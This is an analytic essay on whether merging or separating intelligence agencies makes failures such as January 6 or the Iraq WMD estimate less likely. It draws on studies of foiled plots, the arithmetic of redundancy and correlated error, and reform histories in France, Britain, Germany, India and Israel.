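On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Trump broke into the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying his election defeat. About 140 police officers were hurt. Much of the planning had taken place in public, on social media, and the warnings were widely scattered:

- An FBI analyst in Norfolk, Virginia, reported on January 5 that people online were talking about "war" and sharing maps of tunnels under the Capitol complex. The report reached the Capitol Police's intelligence unit that evening, but the chief said he never saw it.
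- Staff at I&A, the Homeland Security intelligence office, found threats online in the days before. The department's inspector general found in 2022 that the office issued no intelligence report on them until January 8.
- The head of Washington's fusion center was so worried that he arranged a national call with other centers through Mike Sena, the head of their association. The Washington Post reported that centers across the country were worried about the same place and date.

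A joint report by two Senate committees in June 2021 criticised the FBI and I&A for issuing no formal threat assessment, and the Capitol Police for failing to pass its own intelligence to its commanders and officers. In 2023 the GAO found that all ten agencies it examined had seen signs of possible violence, and that several had not fully processed or shared that information. The Justice Department's inspector general found in December 2024 that the FBI had never asked its field offices to check what their informants knew, a step he called basic.

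Two features of the reformed system may have made this harder. Congress had excluded purely domestic terrorism from the NCTC's main job, so the body most experienced in pooling threat reports was not in charge of these. I&A had also been criticized for collecting information on journalists and protesters in Portland, Oregon, in 2020, and its staff told investigators that the criticism had made them hesitant to report. They were wary of repeating the abuses the Church Committee had described, and in this case their caution left the police less prepared.

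The truck attack in New Orleans on January 1, 2025, had little to do with sharing intelligence. The driver, Shamsud-Din Jabbar, killed 14 people, and the FBI concluded that he was inspired by Islamic State and acted alone. The city drew the sharpest criticism. It was replacing its street barriers at the time, and a consultant had warned in 2019 that Bourbon Street was vulnerable to vehicles.

### How foiled plots came to light

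Four failures alone do not show how often the system succeeded, so several researchers have studied plots that failed. In *The Plots That Failed* (2011), Erik Dahl, a political scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School, examined 176 plots against American targets spanning about 25 years. He found that precise, tactical information from informants, undercover officers, ordinary police work or the public usually stopped them. Strategic analysts who pieced together scattered clues mattered much less.

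Kevin Strom and colleagues reached a similar result in *Building on Clues* (2010), a study of 86 foiled and completed plots from 1999 to 2009. More than 80 percent of the foiled plots first came to light through observations by law enforcement or the general public.

Peter Bergen and colleagues at New America, a Washington research organisation, asked a narrower question in *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (2014). They tried to establish what had started the investigation of each of 225 people charged with terrorism in the United States after September 11. Most investigations began with informants, tips from families and communities, or targeted intelligence work. The NSA's bulk collection of telephone records could account for at most 1.8 percent, and its surveillance of foreigners abroad played a part in another 4.4 percent. They could not identify the starting point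 in 28 percent.

These studies are good evidence against the idea that most plots come to light when an analyst combines databases. They are weaker evidence about the overall value of pooling, because they mostly record the first clue. A worried father's call to the police, for example, may lead nowhere until someone checks his son's travel and contacts in federal records. All three studies also rely on public sources, so they miss secret successes, and no study can count the people who gave up before anyone noticed them. Some of the plots may also have been less dangerous than they sounded, because an FBI informant had supplied a fake bomb.

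### The case that integration worked

The reformers' best example is Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in September 2009. According to a 2014 account by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, the NSA was monitoring an email address used by an al Qaeda courier in Pakistan. It intercepted a message from someone in the United States who urgently wanted advice on making explosives, and told the FBI, which identified Zazi in Colorado and followed him to New York.

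In 2009 an NSA interception led agents to put Zazi under surveillance within days, whereas the agency's interceptions in January 2000 had not led to any search inside the United States. But investigators also shared information with New York detectives, who asked a local imam about Zazi. The imam tipped him off, and investigators nearly lost him. He abandoned the plot and flew home, where agents arrested him.

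At the briefing on the Detroit review, John Brennan, the president's counterterrorism adviser, said the agencies had done a "stellar job" of disrupting plots "in every instance over the past year" except this one, according to a transcript published by American Rhetoric. But the Fort Hood shooting had happened two months earlier, and seven months earlier Carlos Bledsoe, a self-described follower of the same al Qaeda branch, had shot two soldiers in Arkansas, killing one. Because the public record contradicts part of Brennan's claim, similar accounts of secret successes deserve some caution.

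Ten former members of the 9/11 Commission wrote in *Today's Rising Terrorist Threat and the Danger to the United States* (Gorton, Kerrey and colleagues, 2014) that government capabilities had "improved dramatically" and that no attack had come close to the scale of 2001. They were judging reforms they had proposed themselves, but they also warned that a quiet period can end without notice. Treverton, who had no such stake, thought the record was relatively positive for the FBI and the NCTC and much more mixed for Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence. That seems about right, because the FBI and the NCTC had the definite job of finding terrorists, while the other two mostly managed other people's work.

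### What the spending bought

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, asked whether all this was worth the money in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). They estimated that the country had spent more than $1 trillion extra on domestic security in the decade after the attacks, and that the annual increase had reached about $75 billion. Then they calculated how many attacks would have to be on the way each year for that increase to pay for itself. For an attack like the failed car bombing of Times Square in 2010, they assumed a loss of $100 million, and they assumed generously that the new spending cut the risk by 45 percent:

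$$\frac{\$75 \text{ billion}}{0.45 \times \$100 \text{ million}} \approx 1{,}667 \text{ attacks a year}$$

That is more than four attacks a day. The result depends heavily on the assumed size of the attack. With a loss of $200 billion, roughly the scale of September 11, the same formula gives about one attack every 14 months. Assuming a larger loss, such as from a nuclear or biological attack, can make the spending look reasonable. Critics of the method also have a point that its inputs are least reliable for rare disasters. But even the September 11 figure requires much more frequent attacks than the country has ever experienced.

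This judgment covers homeland security as a whole, including airport screeners, guards and equipment. Pooling information costs far less. Suppose, hypothetically, that the NCTC, the fusion centers and similar bodies cost $1 billion a year and reduce the risk of a $200 billion attack by 10 percent. They would break even if one such attack would otherwise occur every twenty years. Nobody has measured the actual reduction in risk, and a 2012 Senate investigation could not establish how much the fusion centers had cost.

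## When does merging agencies make failure less likely, and when more likely?

Merging agencies can make failure more likely when they look for the same thing, because it removes the chance that one will catch what another missed. The CIA and the NCTC overlapped in this way in 2009, when both had access to the evidence about Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, though both missed him. A merger can make failure less likely when each agency holds only part of the information needed to see a threat, because it can bring the parts together. In January 2000 the CIA knew about Khalid al Mihdhar's visa and the NSA's database held his companion's surname, but nobody put the two facts together.

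### Several agencies watching for the same threat

Suppose that any one agency has a 50 percent chance of spotting a certain plot. (This figure and the other probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.) One agency misses the plot half the time. Three agencies that work independently all miss it with a probability of

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.125$$

or one time in eight. A merged agency would have to catch 87.5 percent of plots by itself to do as well.

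The political scientist Martin Landau (1969) brought this idea into the study of government. His article opens with a flight that had rudder trouble, which the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Landau remarked that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system". He was arguing against administrators who treated any overlap between agencies as waste.

Landau took the mathematics from John von Neumann, who had worked out in 1956 how to build a dependable computer from unreliable parts. Several identical machines receive the same information, and the operator accepts the majority's answer. Landau, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), says it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability". In the example, each added agency halves the misses. The blog contrasts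 this with a process in which all 100 steps have to work, which succeeds only 36.6 percent of the time even if each step succeeds 99 percent of the time.

Extra agencies also raise extra false alarms. If each one has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmless event for a plot, the chance that at least one of three does so is

$$1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$$

Officials could adopt von Neumann's majority rule and act only when at least two of the three agencies agree. That would cut false alarms to 2.8 percent, but they would miss half of all plots, the same as one agency working alone.

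The bigger weakness is the assumption that the agencies err independently. Suppose that in 40 percent of cases all three rely on the same informant or the same belief, so that they are right or wrong together, as if they were one agency. The chance that all three miss the plot becomes

$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.125 = 0.275$$

| Number of agencies | Missed plots if they err independently | Missed plots if they stand or fall together in 40% of cases |
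|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20.1% |

With this much correlated error, no number of agencies can bring misses below 20 percent. Three agencies could reach 20 percent if they halved the share of cases in which they depend on each other. So after the first few agencies, giving an existing one its own sources is usually better than adding another that reads the same reports.

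### Agencies that each hold part of the picture

Now suppose that a threat becomes visible only to someone who has two particular clues. One agency has a 70 percent chance of finding the first clue, and another has a 70 percent chance of finding the second. If they never compare notes, neither can see the threat, however good its analysts are. If they pool what they find, the chance that both clues are in the pool is

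$$0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$$

Merging the agencies is one way to create the pool, but they can get most of the benefit by sharing information. Say each agency sends its clue to the other 80 percent of the time, and one delivery is enough. Both fail to send only 4 percent of the time, so the chance of seeing the threat is 0.49 × 0.96, or about 0.47. But an agency often doesn't know that its clue would reveal a threat when combined with the other agency's, so it has no reason to send it. This is the best argument for a common database that analysts from both agencies can search.

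Agencies that back each other up are useful because they differ, so it helps to keep their sources, staff and habits separate. When agencies hold complementary clues, those differences get in the way, so these agencies need the opposite design. Incompatible computers and separate security rules keep a second opinion independent, but they also stop agencies from combining their clues.

Most agencies do both jobs, so a simple choice between merging and separating them is too crude. It is better to treat finding the clues, storing them and judging them as separate tasks. In the example, if two independent agencies look for each clue and put what they find in one pool, the chance of finding any one clue rises from 70 to 91 percent, and the chance of finding both is about 83 percent. If one team of analysts recognises what the clues mean half the time, the government sees the threat 41 percent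 of the time. If a second, independent team reads the same pool, that rises to 62 percent. This arrangement, with several collectors, one pool and several readers, costs roughly twice as much as having one of each.

Incentives make competition between agencies harder to run. The economist Gary Becker (2009), in *Competition and Organizational Efficiency*, suggested that the CIA and the FBI might both try to deter terrorism, with more money going to whichever did better. But he noted that each would then gain by withholding information from the other, and that government agencies lack a simple measure of success such as profit, so it would be hard to tell which had done better. Competition suits agencies that check each other's work, but it is harmful when they hold clues that need to be combined.

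### Backups that fail together

Engineers have long experience with backups that turned out not to be independent. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a British Airways Boeing 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in June 1982. The industry had considered this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. Volcanic ash had clogged every engine, and they restarted when the plane dropped out of the ash cloud.

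In 1996 the guidance computer of the first Ariane 5 rocket produced a number too large for it to handle, shut down and passed control to its backup. The backup was identical, so it failed the same way a few milliseconds later, and the rocket broke up. If a part and its backup each have a one-in-10,000 chance of failing, the usual calculation puts the chance of both failing at one in 100 million, but that is correct only if they fail for unrelated reasons.

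Downer also explains that a redundant system needs a mechanism to notice when one part has failed and switch to another. Engineers cannot give that mechanism a backup, because the backup would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. Governments have the same problem when agencies disagree. The NCTC or the president's staff has to decide which agency to believe, and that decision has no backup.

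After September 11, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could make the sites less secure. He identified three ways in which redundancy can backfire:

- **Common-mode error.** An added part can bring down the rest. A guard may be working for the terrorists, and Institutional Investor's *Fail Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* cites Sagan's comparison with extra aircraft engines, any of which might explode.
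- **Social shirking.** Each person does less because others are there to do the job.
- **Overcompensation.** People who feel protected take bigger risks.

The first danger, that a guard is an insider, grows quickly as the force gets larger. If each guard has a 1 percent chance of being an insider (an illustrative figure), a force of ten has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one, and a force of fifty has about a 39 percent chance.

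Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system on a computer. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode error could make the system less secure as it grew, while shirking wasted effort and made common-mode error worse. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire. A simulation can show that these effects are possible, but their size depends on the numbers the modeller puts in.

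Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a larger force also makes insiders easier to control. A small force may not have enough people to require two guards at every critical post. Custodians of nuclear weapons routinely enforce this rule, and Russian guards use three. Bunn's argument seems the better guide for intelligence agencies, because the danger depends on what one insider can do alone. Chelsea Manning could copy the State Department's cables because nobody else had to approve the download.

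Shirking is easier to recognise in the record than correlated error, since the review panel found it in the Detroit case, but correlated error does far more harm. Shirking would have to cut each agency's chance of spotting the plot from 50 percent to about 21 percent before three independent agencies together did worse than one diligent agency.

The political scientist Jonathan Bendor studied redundancy outside national security, and his 1985 book *Parallel Systems* argued that it can make public services more reliable. The research behind the book, *Redundancy in Public Transit*, compared three American regions. In the San Francisco Bay Area, separate agencies ran buses and trains along overlapping routes. The bus agency had two long strikes, and the rail agency had breakdowns and labour disputes, but trouble at one rarely affected the other, so the two together were more reliable than either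 alone.

Washington, D.C., had put its buses and trains under one agency. Bendor expected this arrangement to be less reliable, but it did better than he had predicted, largely because engineers had chosen a cautious design for the rail system. However, the managers cared most about finishing the railway and neglected the ailing buses for several years. The agency saved several million dollars a year by cutting bus routes that ran beside the railway, but there was no clear evidence that the merger itself saved money.

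The buses were neglected much as the Coast Guard's fisheries work and FEMA's disaster work were inside the Department of Homeland Security. In each case, an agency that had absorbed several jobs gave most of its attention to the one its leaders cared about. In Minneapolis-St. Paul, two agencies proposed rival transit plans. Their argument gave legislators a real choice and led to a design that neither side had imagined at the start, but it also became unpleasantly personal.

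These are only three cases, and a rider knows right away when a bus hasn't come, whereas an agency may not learn that it has missed a plot until the attack. Still, the Washington result shows that a single, carefully designed organisation can do better than the arithmetic would lead us to expect.

### The Iraq weapons estimate

In the most damaging American case of correlated error, intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had weapons it did not have. In October 2002, as Congress debated war with Iraq, they produced a National Intelligence Estimate in less than three weeks. It concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear program, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. After the invasion of March 2003, American inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

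President Bush appointed the WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator. It reported in March 2005 that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong" in almost all of its prewar judgments on Iraq's weapons.

Several agencies had endorsed the estimate, but much of their evidence came from the same sources. The claim that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile laboratories depended heavily on one Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball. German intelligence would not let American officers question him, and the Defense Intelligence Agency distributed about a hundred reports based on his account. The estimate also used information from a second source who seemed to support him, although the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled that source a fabricator in May 2002. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made his story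 up.

The agencies also shared the assumption that Iraq was hiding something. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had discovered that Iraq was much closer to a nuclear weapon than American analysts had thought. Analysts resolved not to underestimate Iraq again, and they read missing evidence as a sign of concealment. Malcolm Gladwell warned about this kind of overcorrection.

The disagreement that did exist came from agencies with their own expertise. The CIA believed that aluminium tubes Iraq had ordered were for uranium centrifuges. The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists thought the tubes were probably for ordinary rockets, and they were right. The State Department's small intelligence bureau went further and doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program at all. A single merged agency would probably have settled these disputes internally, and readers of its reports might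 never have heard of them.

But separate agencies did not prevent the mistake. The Energy Department accepted the conclusion about the nuclear program for other reasons, and the agencies broadly agreed on chemical and biological weapons. The public version of the estimate also left out most of the dissent. Redundant agencies help only when they have different evidence and decision-makers pay attention to them.

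McKee (2008), in *The Organizational Design of Intelligence Failures*, considers the faulty intelligence on Iraq's weapons a worse failure than September 11, because it allowed the administration to order an invasion. He argues that nobody can separate evaluating evidence from the decision that will rest on it, so leaders' wishes inevitably shape analysis. The WMD Commission found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments, although it accepted that the atmosphere did not encourage scepticism. The two views are compatible if analysts can tell what their superiors expect without being told.

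The WMD Commission wanted the new Director of National Intelligence to control intelligence collection more firmly, partly through "mission managers", each responsible for a subject such as one hostile country. These managers would plan what to collect and identify gaps, but the commission wanted them to encourage competing analysis rather than impose a single view. It also proposed a research institute outside the government to challenge the agencies' thinking. On weapons proliferation, it recommended a small coordinating center instead of another large body like the NCTC.

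The WMD Commission's plan is close to the design with several readers and one pool. It is more careful than the 9/11 Commission's plan because the WMD Commission had studied a failure in which agreement was the problem. The intelligence reform law of December 2004 had already tried to deal with both failures. According to the CIA's *Evolution of Intel Reform*, arguments about the quality of the Iraq analysis influenced the law. One section of the law requires the Director to make sure agencies do "alternative analysis", in which a team deliberately argues against the prevailing view.

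An assigned critic is a weaker safeguard than an independent agency because the critic usually reads the same reports as everyone else. A critic assigned to Curveball's claims could have questioned the reasoning, but without going back to the source might never have learned about the doubts over the man himself.

### What reaches the top

Even a merged agency has to divide its people into offices, and the divisions determine which clues the same people see. In *The Impossibility of a Neutral Hierarchy* (1989), political scientist Thomas Hammond and Paul Thomas argued that no organisation chart treats all comparisons equally.

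In a hypothetical example, an agency receives one report of a suspicious flight student and one of a forged passport from each of two states, Arizona and Minnesota. An office tells the director when it sees two reports of the same kind. If the agency organises its offices by state, each sees one student and one passport, and the director hears nothing. If it organises them by subject, one office sees both students and reports a pattern. But subject offices would miss a plot that combined one student and one forged passport in the same town, while a state office might catch it.

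The FBI's Phoenix and Minneapolis offices were part of the same agency in August 2001, but they did not connect their flight-school reports. *Why is the Intelligence Community So Difficult to Redesign?* (Hammond, 2007) examines the conflicting goals that reformers face. A merger can't satisfy all of them, because a structure that makes some comparisons easier makes others harder.

Richard Posner argued in a 2009 essay, published alongside Becker's, that organisations lose information as they grow. Each supervisor can oversee only so many people, so a larger organisation needs more layers, and each layer delays orders and loses information. Employees also hoard what they know to make themselves indispensable, and some tell their superiors what they want to hear. On this account, a merger may help information pass between two formerly separate agencies but then lose it on its way to senior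 officials.

Three economists examined whether separate units can coordinate well without a common boss. In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008), Ricardo Alonso, Wouter Dessein and Niko Matouschek modelled a company with two divisions. Each manager knows the local conditions, $\theta$, and the company must choose a decision, $d$, for each division. The first division loses

$$(d_1 - \theta_1)^2 + \delta\,(d_1 - d_2)^2$$

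The first term is the loss from ignoring local conditions, and the second is the loss from being out of step with the other division. The larger $\delta$ is, the more coordination matters.

Suppose local evidence justifies an alert level of 2 at one agency and 8 at another, and a central official wants to minimize their combined losses. The official would set the second agency's level at about 7.1 if $\delta$, the importance of coordination, is 0.1, and at 5.6 if $\delta$ is 1. The second agency wants a level closer to 8, so it has a reason to claim that its evidence justifies 10, and the temptation grows as $\delta$ rises. The official must then decide based on exaggerated reports.

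When the agencies set their own levels, a greater need for coordination improves their communication, because each already has a reason to move toward the other and so has less need to exaggerate. The economists conclude that however important coordination is, separate control works better than central control if the managers' interests are sufficiently aligned.

That last condition is hard to meet, and the CIA and the FBI did not meet it in 2001, when FBI agents advanced by making arrests and winning convictions. The model also deals with coordinating decisions, not discovering plots, and its headquarters can only choose who makes the decisions. It still suggests that a government should try to align agencies' interests before merging them. The rule that intelligence officers must work outside their home agency to reach senior rank is one such attempt.

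### Did Posner change his mind?

In *Preventing Surprise Attacks*, Posner (2005) accused the 9/11 Commission of hindsight and argued that it had exaggerated the benefits of centralising intelligence and ignored both organisation theory and other countries' experience. He saw some hope in the vagueness of the 2004 law, because it left the president free to decide what the new system would look like. *Intelligence Failures* (Garicano and Posner, 2005) used organisational economics to examine the issues raised by both the 9/11 Commission and the WMD Commission.

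Posner's *Remaking Domestic Intelligence* (2005) proposed moving the lead in domestic intelligence from the FBI to a new agency with no power of arrest. His preferred model was Canada's security service. Britain, France, Israel, Germany, India and several other countries also kept this work separate from their national police.

His main reason was that police and intelligence work have different cultures. Police officers build cases and want proof that will stand up in court, while intelligence analysts have to draw uncertain conclusions from fragments. Posner later added that an agency can reward detectives for arrests and convictions, but cannot easily measure how much an intelligence officer has prevented. If both work in one organisation, the best people will choose the job where success is visible.

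Critics said that a new agency would take years to build, citing the trouble at the Department of Homeland Security. Posner replied that combining many unlike agencies was harder than starting a small new one, which might need as few as 1,500 people. He conceded that the United States might have good reasons to differ from other countries. In June 2005 Bush chose a compromise that the WMD Commission had recommended and combined the FBI's national-security divisions into one service inside the Bureau.

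In January 2010, after the Fort Hood shooting, the attempted bombing of a flight to Detroit and a suicide bombing at a CIA base in Afghanistan, Garicano and Posner (2010) called for much larger changes. They said in a Wall Street Journal article, *What Our Spies Can Learn From Toyota*, that the intelligence system was as bankrupt as the American car industry had been, with 16 official agencies and "the sense that nobody is in charge". They suggested that the government consider consolidating most of the agencies into four, for foreign, military, domestic and technical intelligence, on the British pattern.

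Posner's position had changed in one respect. In 2005 he had called the 9/11 Commission's analysis superficial, but the 2010 article accepted that the problems the Commission had identified remained, and treated the number of agencies as a cause. He now recommended the kind of consolidation he had described as difficult.

But he still did not favour central control. The article would have reduced the Director of National Intelligence to a coordinator, with no role as the president's chief intelligence analyst. The four agencies would have kept separate commands, and the domestic one would have resembled the service he proposed in 2005. He consistently held that different kinds of work belong in separate organisations, and in 2010 he added that similar work belongs together. The arithmetic of redundancy casts doubt on that addition, because having one agency for each kind of intelligence leaves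 less chance of a second opinion from someone with different sources.

The article's own examples fit awkwardly with its argument. Garicano and Posner say that in the Fort Hood and Detroit cases the information was already "in their hands but was not acted on", a problem that a merger would not obviously solve. They also cite General Motors dealers in Florida who could not get the company to stop advertising how well its cars drove in snow, even though General Motors was one company with one chief executive. Britain's arrangement did not prevent failure over Iraq either, since its agencies also believed that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons.

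O'Connell (2006) pointed out in *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence* that the intelligence agencies had moved from a decentralised, redundant system toward a more unified one, while congressional oversight remained fragmented among the intelligence, armed services and appropriations committees. O'Connell noted that overlapping bodies may leave the work to each other, as Michael Ting had argued in a 2003 model of bureaucratic redundancy. Committees face a real risk of this because their members have many other duties and little to gain from secret work that voters never see.

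## Do intelligence failures always push agencies together?

Intelligence failures do not always push agencies together. After the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli investigators wanted more organizations to write intelligence assessments, and after the Mumbai attacks of 2008, India's state governments blocked a national counterterrorism center. Other countries have tried full mergers and shared offices, and some of their reforms made no progress.

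### Pearl Harbor and a weak coordinator

In 1941 US Army and Navy codebreakers were both reading Japan's diplomatic messages and divided the work by taking alternate days. Officers in Washington showed the results to a handful of senior people but did not send them to the commanders in Hawaii. Nobody sent those commanders a September message in which Tokyo asked its Honolulu consulate to report ships' positions in Pearl Harbor zone by zone. In Hawaii, the Army assumed the Navy was flying long-range patrols, and the Navy assumed the Army was on full alert. Both were wrong, and Japan's attack killed about 2,400 Americans.

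In 1946, the joint congressional committee that investigated the attack on Pearl Harbor recommended that the government fully integrate Army and Navy intelligence. President Truman later wrote that better coordination of information would have made the attack more difficult, if not impossible.

The National Security Act of 1947 created the CIA but left the armed services and the State Department with their own intelligence staffs. *The Domestic Intelligence Gap* (Burch, 2008) describes a 1948–49 review that found the CIA had very little explicit authority to coordinate other agencies, and that the agencies still duplicated much of each other's work. A 1971 review recommended a director of national intelligence, 33 years before Congress created one. Burch links the 1947 Act mainly to the start of the Cold War, so Pearl Harbor was probably only part of the reason for it.

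### France merges its domestic services

France merged two domestic intelligence services in its Interior Ministry without a disaster to prompt it. The DST hunted spies and terrorists, and the Renseignements généraux (RG), the intelligence branch of the police, had officers all over the country who followed political movements and local unrest. The two services overlapped and competed, especially over Islamist groups. In July 2008 President Nicolas Sarkozy's government combined the DST and much of the RG into one service, the DCRI. The remaining RG officers joined a smaller unit in the ordinary police.

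In March 2012 Mohammed Merah shot dead three soldiers in and around Toulouse, then a teacher and three children at a Jewish school. The DCRI's Toulouse officers had watched him in 2011. The service interviewed him after he returned from Afghanistan and Pakistan, and accepted his claim that he had gone as a tourist. Police inspectors later found poor communication between the DCRI's headquarters and its regional office, and between the DCRI and local police intelligence.

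The merger had closed one gap but opened another, because many of the officers who knew the neighbourhoods now worked for a different and less prestigious service. In 2014 the government renamed the DCRI the DGSI and took it out of the national police, so that it reported directly to the interior minister and could more easily recruit engineers and linguists. It also rebuilt local intelligence as a separate service. Domestic intelligence was separated from the police only in 2014, because the old DST, which Posner had listed among the services separate from the police, had belonged to the national police administration.

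The attacks of January and November 2015 killed 147 people. A parliamentary inquiry then proposed a counterterrorism agency modelled on the American NCTC. The government declined, and in 2017 President Emmanuel Macron set up a coordination center in his own office instead. The 2015 attacks are weak evidence of whether the 2008 merger was a mistake, because the war in Syria had greatly increased the number of suspects.

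### Britain pools its analysts

In October 2002, bombs in Bali killed 202 people, more than 20 of them British. The parliamentary committee that oversees Britain's intelligence agencies concluded that MI5, the domestic service, had made a serious misjudgement by not raising its assessment of the threat in Indonesia.

In June 2003 the British government opened the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre at MI5's headquarters. Its analysts come on loan from MI5, the foreign intelligence service MI6, the signals agency GCHQ, the police, the military and several departments. They write shared assessments and set threat levels. The head of the center reports to the head of MI5, but the agencies that lend the analysts keep their own commands and budgets.

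The center lowered the national threat level in May 2005, and six weeks later four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. The same committee thought the decision was reasonable given the evidence available and probably did not affect the chances of stopping the attack. It also found that MI5 had come across two of the bombers in an earlier investigation but had more urgent suspects to follow. Pooled analysis could not have solved that problem. MI5 hired more people and expanded its regional offices, which worked closely with the police.

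### Germany's states say no

The Gestapo had combined secret intelligence with police powers. In 1949 the Western occupying powers allowed West Germany to set up a domestic intelligence office on condition that it had no police authority. German law has kept intelligence and policing separate ever since, although lawyers disagree about whether the constitution requires it. Each of the 16 states also has its own police force and domestic intelligence office, alongside the federal ones.

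Three of the September 11 pilots had lived in Hamburg. After train bombings in Madrid killed more than 190 people in March 2004, Germany's interior minister, Otto Schily, tried to put the state intelligence offices under federal control, but the states refused. That December he opened the Joint Counter-Terrorism Centre in Berlin instead. About 40 federal and state agencies send people there, and no director can give them orders. Police and intelligence officers work in separate units and meet for a daily briefing. Germany later added a shared index of terrorism suspects.

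A second failure came to light in November 2011. A neo-Nazi cell called the National Socialist Underground (NSU) had murdered ten people between 2000 and 2007, nine of them men of Turkish or Greek background who mostly ran or worked in small shops. Police in several states had investigated the murders for years, often suspecting the victims' families or Turkish gangs, while the intelligence office in Thuringia had been paying a leading neo-Nazi from the killers' circle as an informant. Soon after the exposure, an official at the federal office shredded files on informants, and the office's president resigned the next year.

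People drew different lessons from the failure. Those who blamed the lack of communication between states wanted stronger federal coordination. Many on the left thought the intelligence offices themselves were the problem and wanted to abolish them or start again. The government opened a joint center on right-wing extremism within weeks, and a 2015 law strengthened the federal office and required the state offices to share more information with it.

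In December 2016 Anis Amri drove a lorry into a Berlin Christmas market and killed 12 people. Officials at the Joint Counter-Terrorism Centre had discussed him several times and judged an attack unlikely. The next month Thomas de Maizière, then interior minister, proposed replacing the state intelligence offices with a single federal one, but the states refused again.

### India's states block a counterterrorism center

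In November 2008 ten gunmen from the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba attacked hotels, a railway station and other places in Mumbai, killing 166 people. An inquiry for the state of Maharashtra found that officials had handled intelligence warnings in a confused way and that the police had responded poorly.

Gateway House's *Counter-terrorism and federalism* (2014) recounts that Parliament approved a National Investigation Agency within weeks. The agency could take over terrorism cases without a state's consent, so the states did give up some power.

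The National Counter Terrorism Centre came later and met more resistance. The government modelled it on the American NCTC but put it inside the Intelligence Bureau, the secretive domestic intelligence service, and proposed to give it powers of arrest and seizure, which the American center lacks. The Home Ministry created it by executive order on February 3, 2012, and it was due to start work on March 1.

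About a dozen chief ministers, the heads of state governments, objected. India's constitution gives the states responsibility for police and public order. Mamata Banerjee, the chief minister of West Bengal, said that Delhi had not consulted the states properly and that such orders only widened the "trust-deficit" (Rediff, 2012). According to The Hindu, she wanted police work to "remain the prerogative of the State". Chari's *National Counter Terrorism Centre for India* suggests a more partisan worry, as most of the objectors came from parties opposed to the governing Congress party and seemed to believe that it would use the center to harass them. The Home Ministry replied that the center was unavoidable, partly because Delhi could not send its own forces into a state on its own initiative.

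The objections stopped the plan. According to Governance Now's *NCTC continues to hang in mid-air* (2012), the government withdrew the order and met the chief ministers on May 5. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh assured them that the center would only coordinate, but IDSA's *India’s Counter Terrorism Policies are Mired in Systemic Weaknesses* concluded that the chief ministers had "virtually vetoed" it.

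Narendra Modi, then chief minister of Gujarat, was one of the objectors. *CM questions UPA Government’s motive behind creation of NCTC*, published on his website, narendramodi.in, reported that he wanted a strong anti-terrorism law but called the order unconstitutional. He became prime minister in 2014, and his government did not build the center either. It relied on the Multi-Agency Centre, an older office in the Intelligence Bureau where agencies exchange information.

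### Israel looks for a second opinion

On October 5, 1973, Israeli military intelligence rated the chance of war "lower than low". At about 4:30 the next morning, its director changed his mind and warned that Egypt and Syria would attack at 6 p.m., but they attacked at 2 p.m.

Israel set up the Agranat Commission (1974), under the head of its Supreme Court, to find out why Egypt and Syria had been able to surprise it in 1973. It concluded that analysts had kept to a theory known as "the conception" long after it was out of date. The theory was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to hit Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Analysts had many warnings, but took Egypt's troop movements for an exercise and Syria's for defence. Military intelligence had also promised that it would always give enough warning to call up the reserves, and the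 army had built its plans on that promise.

Only one body, military intelligence, produced assessments for the government, so no rival analysts were in a position to question its theory before ministers. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, lists the commission's four remedies:

- The prime minister would have an intelligence adviser from outside the military.
- The Foreign Ministry's research unit would become stronger and take the lead on political analysis.
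- The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, would have its own analysts.
- Military intelligence would limit itself to military questions.

Much of this came from a 1963 report that Yigael Yadin, a retired general and archaeologist, had co-written. It proposed an intelligence adviser and a stronger Foreign Ministry unit, but the government shelved most of it. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* describes Yadin's seat on the Agranat Commission as his chance to try again. The Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence also began as older proposals.

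Israel carried out only part of the plan. The Mossad and the Foreign Ministry got research staffs, and military intelligence set up a small "devil's advocate" unit to argue against its own assessments. The proposed adviser never became a lasting source of independent advice, and military intelligence remained the leading assessor. Zvi Zamir, who headed the Mossad in 1973, blamed military intelligence's resistance and two senior ministers, Shimon Peres and Yigal Alon, who he said did not want the new prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, to gain control of intelligence. Between 2003 and 2007, three more panels reviewed this arrangement. One wanted to give political intelligence to the Mossad, and another wanted an intelligence staff beside the prime minister, but little came of either proposal.

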